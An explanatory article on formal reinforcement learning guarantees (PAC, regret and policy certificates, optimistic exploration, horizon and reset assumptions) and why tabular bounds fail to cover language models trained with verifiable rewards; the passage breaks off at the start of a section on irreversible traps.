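# Formal reinforcement learning guarantees and large learned policies

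## Policies, values and what a guarantee asserts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Theorists have proved that certain algorithms reach near-optimal behaviour after a bounded amount of experience, and that certain trained policies achieve at least a stated level of performance. Engineers now use reinforcement learning to train language models with billions of parameters to solve mathematics problems, and anyone about to deploy such a model would like a similar guarantee of how often it will answer new problems correctly. Whether the existing proofs provide one depends on what they assume and which quantity they bound.

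### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In an episodic problem, the agent (the program that acts) begins in a starting state, acts for H steps, and then begins again. H is called the horizon, and the total reward over one episode is called the return.

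A language model fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward at the end is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

Two functions do most of the work in the theory. The value function V gives the expected reward from a state to the end of the episode under a given policy. The Q-function gives the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the two obey the Bellman equation, here in the finite-horizon form that Chaudhry and Ren, in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade:

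$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V^*_h(s) = \max_a Q^*_h(s,a)$$

The subscript h is the step number. The value after the last step is zero, so one can compute the values by working backwards from there.

Suppose a sorting machine is either running or jammed. A running machine can go slow, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it running, or fast, which earns 2 but jams it half the time. A jammed machine has one action, a repair, which earns a reward of −2 and gets it running again. Each episode lasts three steps.

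| Step | Q*(running, slow) | Q*(running, fast) | V*(running) | V*(jammed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + ½·2 + ½·(−2) = 2 | 3 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + ½·3 + ½·0 = 3.5 | 4 | −2 + 3 = 1 |

The best policy goes slow twice and then fast, for an expected return of 4. Always going slow gives 3, and so does always going fast. Going fast is best on the last step because of the horizon. If the machine jams then, the repair comes after the episode ends and isn't counted in the return.

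For problems with no natural end, theorists usually discount future rewards instead, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as the horizon and equals 10 when γ = 0.9. The choice of γ can change which policy is best. Starting from a running machine with γ = 0.9, always going slow is worth 10 and always going fast about 7.6. With γ = 0.5 the values are 2 and 2.4, so going fast is better. The two policies are equal at γ = 2/3. A theorem's guarantee that a policy is "near-optimal" is therefore relative to the chosen horizon or discount.

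This arithmetic used the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learner does not know at first. It has to estimate them, or the Q-function itself, from experience. Jamieson explains in *Online Reinforcement Learning* why estimating Q* is harder than estimating an average reward. The agent sees its immediate reward directly, but Q* also depends on optimal future play, which the agent cannot observe.

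### From tables to networks

The machine needs only a handful of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and step. Problems small enough for these numbers to be stored in a table are called tabular. Language is too large for a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, and a training run will visit almost none of them. The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table with a parameterised function such as a neural network, so that experience in one state changes the estimates in similar states.

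Two algorithms recur in the literature on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. The deep Q-network (DQN), introduced by Mnih and colleagues in 2013, trains a network to approximate Q* by moving its output towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), two engineering choices stabilise it: the algorithm replays stored experience, which makes successive samples less correlated, and it computes its targets with a separate copy of the network, because they would otherwise shift with every update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. As *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) describes, its objective clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which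 discourages large changes in a single update.

Proofs for the tabular case do not automatically apply to either algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists "assuming tabular convergence transfers to neural networks" among the field's practical pitfalls.

### The parts of a guarantee

A benchmark result for the tabular case shows what a guarantee is made of. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives it roughly like this: in any finite MDP with S states, A actions and horizon H, an algorithm can return a policy within ε of optimal, with probability at least 1−δ, after about SAH³/ε² episodes. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct".)

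The guarantee assumes that the states and actions are finite, the process is Markov, the environment stays fixed while the agent learns, the agent can start again after every H steps, and rewards lie in a known range, usually 0 to 1. Some of these assumptions are so routine that they appear only in a paper's notation.

The guarantee bounds the gap between the expected return of the policy the algorithm outputs and the best achievable expected return. For two states, two actions, three steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 10,800 episodes, which is a lot for such a small problem but feasible. If S, the number of states, were the number of possible texts, the formula would require more data than anyone could collect.

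The confidence level, 1−δ, is a probability over training runs, which vary in the data the agent happens to collect and in any random choices the algorithm makes. With δ = 0.05, at most one training run in twenty returns a policy worse than the guaranteed level. This does not mean that the policy succeeds 95% of the times it is used. In the general pattern that Steier extracts from the literature, the number of episodes required grows with log(1/δ), so cutting the failure rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 takes only about two and a half times as many episodes.

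The last part is scope: the benchmark covers every environment in a class, so it has to allow for the worst one. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that for any algorithm, there is a deterministic MDP with A actions and horizon H in which it needs about H·Aᴴ/2 time steps for an even chance of returning an optimal policy. With three actions and a horizon of 200, that is more than 10⁹⁷ time steps. Yet when they ran PPO on 155 deterministic environments drawn from common benchmarks, it found an optimal policy within five million time steps in 95 of them.

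These results are consistent because the theorem concerns the hardest environment of a given size, and the benchmarks are evidently not the hardest. A bound that depends on the particular environment can be far smaller, but computing it requires knowing the relevant property of that environment. To compute such bounds, Laidlaw and colleagues had to enumerate every state of all 155 benchmarks, which nobody can do for a conversation or a city street.

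### Procedures and finished policies

Steier's benchmark is a guarantee about a learning procedure, and it holds before the procedure has run. Other guarantees, called certificates, concern one finished policy. A certificate is a bound, computed after training, on how well or how safely that policy will behave. The two kinds of guarantee need different premises.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide a certificate for language models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of task (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries). They then computed, at 95% confidence, a lower bound on each finished model's accuracy on new questions from the same source. The bounds were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. Their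 formula uses the model's score on training questions and the number of bits needed to describe how training changed its weights. It does not depend on the training process, so they could first train a large version by a method with no guarantee of its own, then transfer what it learned into a much more compact update.

Other certificates come from formal proof. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods that give a solver a trained network and a safety property, such as that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The solver looks for an input that violates the property or tries to prove that none exists, and here too it makes no difference how the network was trained.

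This distinction matters for neural networks because a guarantee about a training procedure has to account for exploration, the optimiser and everything the network might have learned along the way, while a certificate only requires checking the trained policy. However, a certificate does not cover the next training run, so every retrained model needs a new one. A procedure guarantee limits how often training goes wrong, but it does not show whether a particular policy came from a run that went wrong.

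Some work combines guarantees proved in advance with certificates issued during learning. An agent's performance can fall sharply in the middle of learning, for example when it starts to explore a new part of the environment. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore design algorithms that issue a certificate before each episode, so that a doctor, say, could step in when the certified quality is too low. They also prove in advance that, with high probability, every certificate will be valid and the certificates will tighten as data accumulates. Those proofs cover environments with finitely many states, not neural-network policies.

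### How a guarantee can fail in use

A correct theorem can be useless if a premise is false, the bound is vacuous, or the bounded quantity is not the one that matters.

False premises are the most dangerous, because the resulting number can look excellent. Steier gives the example of a bound for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. An engineer who applies it to features taken from an arbitrary deep network has usually violated realizability, the assumption that the true object lies in the class of functions under consideration, and cannot detect this from the formula. Zhu and colleagues state that their main bound holds only if users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Otherwise, the certificate no longer applies, and computing another requires correctly labelled examples of the new questions.

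A vacuous bound is valid but carries no information. In the sorting machine, the worst possible policy has an expected return of 2.25 and the best has 4, so a guarantee of being within 2 of optimal holds for every policy. Dann and colleagues note that certificates as wide as the largest possible gap would always be valid, so their definition also limits how large the certificates can be over time.

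In practice, bounds become vacuous because their penalties grow with the size of the problem. The penalty in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues grows with the square root of the ratio of the update's description length to the number of training questions. For their 456,285 mathematics questions, with 64 sampled answers to each, it reaches 100 percentage points once the description passes roughly 130 kilobytes. Past that point the bound guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero, or at least some negative number. Every bound was vacuous in this way when they applied the method to the same model with a standard LoRA adapter, a common kind of small trainable add-on. Long horizons can also make bounds vacuous. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier bounds of this statistical type grew so fast with the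 discount factor that they were numerically vacuous at the effective horizons typical of modern problems. A bound can also be vacuous because it requires too much data, as with a requirement of 10⁹⁷ steps. Anyone who puts in the numbers can at least see that a bound is vacuous, and more data or a tighter proof will sometimes fix it.

More data doesn't help if the bound is on the wrong quantity. Most of the theory bounds expected return, which can be high even if the policy occasionally fails disastrously. Dann and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own certificates and suggest that high-stakes uses may need certificates that reflect how much the return varies. Safety proofs have a similar problem. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a robustness check at every time step and still end up violating a safety requirement, because small errors accumulate over a long run.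 The mathematics model's certificate covers only the average rate at which a checker accepts the final answer, not whether the reasoning is sound or how likely the model is to succeed on any one question. In the three-step machine, a policy certified as exactly optimal goes fast on the last step and half the time leaves a jam that someone else has to clear.

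## PAC, regret and certificate bounds for small state spaces

Steier's benchmark concerns the policy an algorithm outputs when it stops. Many tabular theorems instead use the optimality gap to measure the agent's performance while it is still learning. For episode k, the gap Δₖ is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy the agent used in that episode. The agent never observes Δₖ, because it does not know the best expected return and sees only a noisy sample of its policy's expected return.

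### Mistakes, regret and certificates

An older kind of PAC guarantee limits the number of mistakes, where an episode is a mistake at tolerance ε if its gap exceeds ε. With probability at least 1−δ, the total number of mistakes over an unlimited run must stay below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The idea goes back to Kakade (2003). In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) called algorithms with this guarantee PAC-MDP and analysed the main ones in a single framework. For problems without episodes, theorists count time steps instead, as *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) does.

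Regret is the sum of the gaps over the first K episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most HK, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below HK. The usual bounds grow with √K, so the average gap per episode shrinks towards zero.

In the sorting machine example from the previous section, an agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. The best policy has an expected return of 4, always going slow gives 3, and the worst policy gives 2.25. Suppose an agent uses the best policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it uses the worst. Over a million episodes it loses 1.75 in each of 1,000 episodes, so its regret is 1,750. Its regret grows with √K, but it never stops making mistakes, so it has no finite PAC bound at any tolerance below 1.75. An agent that always goes slow makes no mistakes at a tolerance of 1, but its regret after a million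 episodes is a million.

In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out that many PAC algorithms take ε as an input and stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. They also note that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, if it did so rarely enough.

A low-regret algorithm can still produce one good policy. Jamieson gives the standard conversion, which picks one of the K policies at random, so that its expected gap from the optimal policy is the expected regret divided by K. If regret grows as √K, this expected gap falls below ε once K is proportional to 1/ε². The chance that the chosen policy's gap is more than twice its expected value is at most one half, so repeating the procedure a few times and keeping the policy that tests best gives high confidence. The conversion does not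 limit the number of mistakes made during learning.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill propose uniform-PAC as an alternative. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1−δ, the polynomial limit on mistakes holds for every ε at the same time. The agent that always goes slow fails this test because all its episodes are mistakes at a tolerance of 0.5. The agent that errs on square-numbered episodes also fails. With probability at least 1−δ, a uniform-PAC algorithm converges to optimal behaviour.

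Uniform-PAC implies the ordinary PAC guarantee immediately, since one can pick any single ε. The regret bound takes one more step. An episode with a gap of 1.75 counts as a mistake at every tolerance from 0 up to 1.75, so adding up the mistake counts over all tolerances recovers the regret exactly. If there are at most C/ε² mistakes at each tolerance, then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \int_0^H \#\{k \le K : \Delta_k > \varepsilon\}\, d\varepsilon \;\le\; \int_0^H \min\{K,\, C/\varepsilon^2\}\, d\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\sqrt{CK}.$$

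A PAC bound at one fixed tolerance ε gives a much weaker regret bound. It allows the maximum loss H in C/ε² episodes and a loss of ε in each of the rest, so the regret bound over K episodes is CH/ε² + εK. For a fixed ε, this grows linearly with K. Choosing ε to suit a particular K only reduces it to order K^(2/3), rather than √K.

The regret bound here holds with high probability, and that qualification is necessary. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill prove that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound at small tolerances with expected regret that grows more slowly than K, even when the environment has one state, two actions and one step. To make finitely many mistakes, the algorithm must eventually stop choosing the worse action. In a different environment where that action is the better one, the same early rewards can occur with some small probability, and the algorithm will then stop choosing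 the better action and lose a fixed amount in every later episode. These runs make expected regret grow linearly in K, though a high-probability bound can exclude them.

*Policy Certificates*, by Dann and colleagues, defines per-episode certificates that, unlike these bounds, identify the bad episodes. Each certificate consists of an interval for the expected return of the policy the agent is about to use and an upper limit on that policy's gap. With probability at least 1−δ, all the certificates in a run must be correct. The stronger version of the definition also requires a bound, for every ε, on the number of episodes in which the limit exceeds ε. Because the true gap never exceeds its certified limit, this version implies uniform-PAC, and therefore the PAC and regret guarantees.

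### Why optimism works

Random exploration can fail badly even in a small environment, as in Jamieson's example of a combination lock. At each of H steps, one action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes after H correct actions. With four actions and 20 steps, the environment has only 21 states, but an agent choosing at random needs about 4²⁰ episodes, or roughly a trillion, to see one reward.

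The algorithms with good guarantees avoid this through optimism, which means assigning high values to whatever they have not yet tried enough. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, is the simplest to explain.

1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known once the count reaches a threshold m.
2. For known pairs, it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the visits so far. The threshold comes from a confidence interval, and is high enough for the estimates to be accurate.
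3. For unknown pairs, it assumes that the action leads to the maximum reward on every remaining step.
4. It computes the best policy for this partly imaginary environment and follows it.

The assumption about unknown pairs can only raise their values, so the policy's return in the imaginary environment is at least the true optimum, apart from small estimation errors. The real return can differ much from the imaginary one only if the agent reaches an unknown pair, and then by at most H. If the chance of reaching one is below ε/(2H), the expected loss from this source is less than ε/2, and the policy is near-optimal. Otherwise, the agent has at least an ε/(2H) chance of visiting an unknown pair and learning from it.

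Learning of this kind has to end, because there are only SA pairs and each becomes known after m visits. The number of mistakes is therefore at most about 2mSAH/ε. For a robot on a 10×10 grid with four possible moves, 20 steps per episode, and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum return of 20, this limit is about 16,000m. R-max can also stop improving while a slightly better policy exists. In the standard analysis, it fixes its estimates for a pair after m visits, so it keeps the same policy for ever once all the relevant pairs are known.

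UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the threshold with a bonus that shrinks gradually. In the simple version that Jamieson analyses, the agent works backwards from the last step and computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a)\Big\}, \qquad b_h(s,a) = H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KHSA/\delta)}{2\,n_h(s,a)}}.$$

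Here P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state, n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and V̂ is the largest Q̂ in a state. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q̂. On the grid, with δ = 0.05 and 3.2 million episodes, the bonus is about 74/√n. It exceeds the maximum possible return of 20 until the fourteenth visit and falls to 1 after about 5,500 visits.

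The proof first uses a standard inequality for averages to establish the confidence intervals. With probability at least 1−δ, using observed frequencies instead of true probabilities changes the expected optimal value of the next state by no more than the bonus, for every pair, step and episode at once. When these bounds hold, Q̂ is never below Q*, by induction backward from the last step. After the last step, both are zero. If Q̂ is at least Q* at step h+1, the bonus at step h covers any underestimate, so Q̂ is at least Q* at step h too.

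Optimism then makes it possible to bound the gap without knowing the optimum. Since V̂ is at least V*, the gap of the agent's policy is at most V̂ minus that policy's true value, which is how much the agent overestimates its own policy. This overestimate is the expected sum of the errors at the state-action pairs the agent visits, and each error is roughly the size of the pair's bonus. An episode can therefore be bad only if the agent is likely to visit pairs with large bonuses, which are the ones it has rarely visited before, and visiting them reduces their bonuses.

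The remaining step is to add up the errors. The jth visit to a state-action pair contributes an error proportional to 1/√j, so n visits contribute at most 2√n. For each step of the episode, the total over K episodes is largest when the visits are spread evenly over the SA pairs. It is then at most 2√(SAK), which gives the √K in regret bounds.

Getting the best dependence on S and H requires tighter error bounds. UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, places a confidence region around all S transition probabilities for each state-action pair. Azar and colleagues instead bound the error in a single number, the expected optimal value of the next state. They also base the bonus on how much the next state's value varies, rather than on its maximum. The sum of these variances over an episode cannot exceed the variance of the total return, so the errors accumulate with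 √H instead of H. Over T time steps, UCRL2's regret bound is of order HS√(AT), while UCBVI's is of order √(HSAT) once T is large. For the grid, this reduces the number of episodes needed for a given average loss by a factor of SH, or 2,000.

An optimistic algorithm can also produce certificates with little extra computation. The algorithm ORLC from *Policy Certificates* computes a pessimistic value for its policy alongside the optimistic one, and the certificate is the difference between the two at the starting state. Dann and colleagues tested an extension for environments whose rewards depend on an observed context, such as a patient's background. Their 2019 simulation had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps. When they changed the distribution of contexts after two million episodes, the true optimality gap rose sharply and so did the certificates (the correlation between them was 0.94).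 The certificates tracked the change because the agent observed each context and the assumed linear relation between context and reward still held. They would not have remained valid if that relation had changed.

UCBVI is not uniform-PAC, even though its regret bound is nearly optimal. Its bonus contains the logarithm of the total number of episodes, which keeps growing, so the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill's UBEV algorithm fixes this with confidence intervals that shrink like √(log log n / n), where n counts only the visits to a given state-action pair. These intervals hold for an unlimited number of episodes.

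### The settled rate

For years, the optimal regret rate held only after a minimum number of episodes, called the burn-in. For UCBVI, the burn-in is about S³AH³ episodes, or 32 billion on the grid. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a modified version of the MVP algorithm has regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, from the first episode. Dividing this bound by K and setting the result equal to ε gives the SAH³/ε² episodes of Steier's benchmark.

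For the grid, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100 × 4 × 20³ = 3.2 million episodes at a tolerance of 1 and 320 million at a tolerance of 0.1. A simulator that runs a million moves per second would run the 3.2 million episodes in about a minute.

The rate allows the transition probabilities to differ across the H steps. If they stay the same, as in an ordinary grid, the leading term drops to SAH²/ε², or 160,000 episodes. However, ORLC's bound for this case has a second term, S²AH³/ε, which comes to 320 million episodes on the grid. The leading term is larger only at tolerances below roughly 1/(SH), which here is 0.0005.

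No algorithm can improve on SAH³/ε² episodes across all environments of a given size, except in constants and logarithms. The matching lower bound is that, for any algorithm and any number of episodes below a small constant times SAH³/ε², there is an environment with S states and A actions in which the algorithm has at least a fixed probability of failing to return an ε-optimal policy. In the hard environments, the agent effectively tests one action in one state at one step per episode, then collects either a reward of order H or nothing. Detecting an advantage of ε in payoffs that noisy takes about H²/ε² trials. Any of the SAH combinations could be the good one, so the total is SAH × H²/ε². Fewer episodes might suffice under an additional assumption that rules out such environments.

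The regret upper bound of Zhang and colleagues contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. With the grid's numbers and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 14 million, so the bound does not imply that 3.2 million episodes are enough for the grid.

UCBVI's constants are also large. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reduced them and corrected the original analysis, which they believe omitted a factor of e. Their bound for fixed transition probabilities includes the term 616eH²S²AL², where L is a logarithm. On the grid, their complete bound is vacuous until about three trillion episodes, because it exceeds HK, the regret of an agent that earns no reward. If the transition probabilities were known, a program could solve the same problem in milliseconds.

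These constants affect behaviour as well as proofs, because the algorithms use them to decide how much to explore. In their 2017 experiments on random environments, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill had to shorten the waiting periods in several PAC algorithms, by a factor of 1,000 for two of them and a million for a third. With the settings the theorems require, those algorithms would not have updated their policies once in ten million episodes, even with five states. More recently, Drago and colleagues compared UCBVI with MVP in random environments with three states and three actions. Although MVP has an optimal rate, the growth of its regret only began to slow after about a million episodes, and UCBVI with variance-based bonuses did far better. In a standard five-state exploration problem, Drago and colleagues' smaller bonuses cut UCBVI's regret by a factor of 1.87 compared with the original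 version. A better rate therefore does not guarantee a better algorithm at a realistic scale, and applying these bounds to a real problem requires knowing the constants.

### Text as a table of states

The constants hardly matter for language models because the number of states is so large. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half the size assumed earlier, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ (50,000¹⁰⁰) possible histories of 100 tokens, and each is a separate state. The settled rate is at least proportional to the number of states, so it requires more than 10⁴⁷⁰ episodes whatever the tolerance. A training run that sampled a billion answers of this length would visit at most 10¹¹ histories. In *Recent Advances of Statistical Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Vakili (2024) put the number of states at 10¹⁷⁰ for the game of Go and 10¹⁰⁰ for Atari games, and observe that an agent in such problems never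 visits most states.

This breaks the proof at its first step, because counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same state. A history the agent has never seen keeps the maximum bonus. Run on text in this form, UCBVI would assign the highest possible value to every untried continuation, most of which are gibberish, and would keep trying new ones for longer than any training run could last.

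Unlike in a general MDP, the transitions in text generation are known, because choosing a token adds it to the history, but the agent still does not know which answers the checker will accept. If the checker accepts only one of the 10⁴⁷⁰ answers and gives no partial credit, the problem is a combination lock, and in the worst case no algorithm can do much better than trying answers one by one. Defining the state as the last three tokens does not help. It still leaves about 10¹⁴ states, and the process is no longer Markov because whether an answer is correct depends on earlier tokens.

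### Bounds that depend on the environment

A more serious objection is that worst-case rates are misleading, as PPO's results on Laidlaw and colleagues' benchmarks suggest. Instance-dependent bounds use measurable properties of the particular environment instead of the worst case.

One such property is how clearly the best action stands out. The action gap, V*(s) − Q*(s,a), is the amount the agent loses by taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Jamieson shows that a suboptimal action stops adding to UCBVI's regret bound once its bonus is small compared with its gap. The total then contains about H³/gap for each suboptimal action in each state at each step, and it grows with log K rather than √K. (Optimal actions, whose gap is zero, need separate treatment.)

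Suppose that on the grid each state has one best move at every step and the other three have a gap of 1. Then there are 6,000 suboptimal combinations of state, action and step, each adding about 8,000 to the gap-dependent bound, for a total of 48 million. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the worst-case bound √(SAH³K) reaches 48 million only after about 720 million episodes, so it is the tighter bound for shorter runs.

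Regret bounds can also depend on how random the environment is. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same algorithm has regret of order √(SAHK·var) + SAH², where var measures how much returns vary by chance. In a deterministic environment var is zero, so the bound grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes K. For a deterministic grid, the bound is about 160,000, equivalent to earning nothing for 8,000 episodes.

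Text generation with an automatic checker is close to this best case, since the transitions and the checker's verdicts are deterministic. But the remaining term, SAH², is larger than 10⁴⁷⁰, while an agent that never gives a correct answer loses at most 1 per episode. Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a term of this order is unavoidable for the tabular class.

Bounds on finding the best policy can be better than bounds on regret, because the agent is free to perform badly while it explores. Jamieson takes an example from Wagenmaker and colleagues in which the most rewarding first action leads to a poorly understood state with a small probability p, while a worse action leads there every time. A low-regret algorithm mostly takes the rewarding action, so it needs about 1/p times as many episodes to learn what to do in that state. If p is 0.01, the difference is a factor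 of 100. The cost of identifying the optimal policy exactly is governed by

$$C^*(M) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \inf_\pi \max_{s} \frac{1}{w^\pi_h(s)} \sum_{a:\,\Delta_h(s,a)>0} \frac{1}{\Delta_h(s,a)^2},$$

where w is the probability that the exploring policy π is in state s at step h, and Δ is the action gap. The inner sum is the cost of telling the actions apart once the agent is in the state, and 1/w is the cost of getting there.

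This can be far smaller than the worst-case rate when the gaps are large and one policy reaches all the important states often. But the probabilities w at any one step sum to at most 1. If N states at that step each require a choice that matters, the exploring policy visits at least one of them with probability 1/N or less, so C* is at least N when the gaps are no larger than 1. In text, N is very large even among good answers. A solution with 50 places where either of two words would do has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, versions, and after the last such place each version is a separate state with its own next token to learn.

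Allowing a small tolerance does not remove the problem. An algorithm can usually ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, but in text some policy reaches any given history with certainty by writing it. Neu and Vakili point out that an agent can learn from so few visits only by exploiting structure that visited and unvisited states share, which a table does not represent.

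## Bounded horizons, resets and mistakes that cannot be undone

The tabular bounds also assume that every episode ends after H steps and that the agent then returns to the start. A short episode limits how much reward one bad decision can lose, and a reset stops that loss from carrying over. Without resets, no algorithm can perform well in every environment with three states.

### What a longer episode costs

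Steier's benchmark of SAH³/ε² episodes contains three factors of H. Two come from the units of ε. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the return of an episode is at most H, so a fixed tolerance ε becomes a smaller fraction of the maximum return as episodes get longer. Writing the tolerance as that fraction, ε′ = ε/H, turns the bound into SAH/ε′². The third factor arises because the transition probabilities can differ between steps, so the agent has to learn H transition tables instead of one. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the leading term is SA/ε′².

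The horizon then remains only in the lower-order terms, which for ORLC on the 10×10 grid were far larger than the leading term of 160,000 episodes. The table compares these terms, without constants and logarithms, for three algorithms on that grid at the same tolerance of 5% of the maximum return. The formulas come from a comparison in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020), the paper that introduced MVP.

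| Algorithm | Lower-order term | Episodes of 20 steps | Episodes of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORLC | S²AH²/ε′ | 320 million | 3.2 trillion |
| UCBVI | S²AH/ε′ | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| MVP | S²A/ε′ | 800,000 | 800,000 |

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed for learning must grow at least in proportion to the horizon H, even when the total reward per episode is at most 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, giving an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only polynomially in log H.

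Their algorithm first rounds all possible transition probabilities and rewards to a fine scale and solves every rounded MDP. This produces a finite list of policies that includes a near-optimal one for any MDP of the given size. The length of the list is a power of H, but the number of episodes depends only on the logarithm of that length. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm simulates episodes from transitions it has already recorded. It runs the policy for real only if the simulation would run out of recorded transitions too often. Such a policy must visit some state-action pair more often than earlier policies did, so the algorithm needs only a limited number of real runs.

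This settled the conjecture, but the algorithm is impractical because it takes exponential time and its bound for the grid is of order S⁵A⁴/ε′³, or about 2×10¹⁶ episodes. MVP runs in polynomial time. The leading term of its bound matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, which have a horizon of one step, so planning far ahead requires hardly any extra episodes when the number of states is fixed.

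This conclusion depends on the normalisation. In an episode of 2,000 steps, a tolerance of 5% allows the agent to lose 100 steps' worth of reward. Limiting the loss to one step's worth, however long the episode, requires setting ε′ to 1/H, and MVP's bound then becomes SAH² + S²AH.

A language model scored by an automatic checker satisfies the normalisation, because the total reward is 0 or 1 whatever the length of the answer. Both papers also allow the whole reward to arrive in a single step. But S grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so the bound is not useful here even without H.

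### Learning in one continuous run

For problems without resets, theorists let the agent run for T steps and compare its total reward with T times the best achievable long-run average. They usually assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy eventually gets from the first to the second. The diameter is the longest such journey, measured in expected steps under the fastest policy:

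$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The sorting machine has a diameter of 2. Repairing a jam takes one step, and jamming a running machine takes two on average, since going fast jams it half the time. The diameter would be 1,000 if each repair worked only one time in a thousand, and infinite if repairs never worked.

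Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter D and proved that UCRL2 has regret of order DS√(AT). They also proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT) in general. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) reports achieving that rate up to logarithmic factors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCRL2's bound is informative only once T exceeds roughly D²S²A. Leaving out constants, this threshold is 32 steps for the original machine and 8 million for the hard-to-repair one, and an agent that does not know D cannot calculate it.

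D appears in the proof because UCRL2 plans for the most favourable environment that fits its data. In that environment, the total reward from two different starting states can differ by at most about D, since the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one within D steps on average. This limits how much reward the agent can lose from an error in an estimated transition probability. If the agent can never get back from some state, there is no such limit.

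Optimistic algorithms also fail when some states are unreachable, because they assign those states high values and keep trying to reach them, so regret grows linearly with T. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives an example from the Atari game Breakout, where a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of moves can produce it from an intact wall. The paper's algorithm, TUCRL, treats a transition as impossible once the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing it. However, the paper assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, so TUCRL does not handle states that the agent can enter but never leave.

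More recent theory often makes the same assumption. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies the smallest possible regret in the long run, and one of its bounds grows with the cube of the diameter.

### One unknown fatal action

A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can obtain. For example, an environment might have three states: a start, a good state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and a dead state that gives 0 forever. From the start, one of two buttons leads to the good state and the other to the dead state, but the agent does not know which is which.

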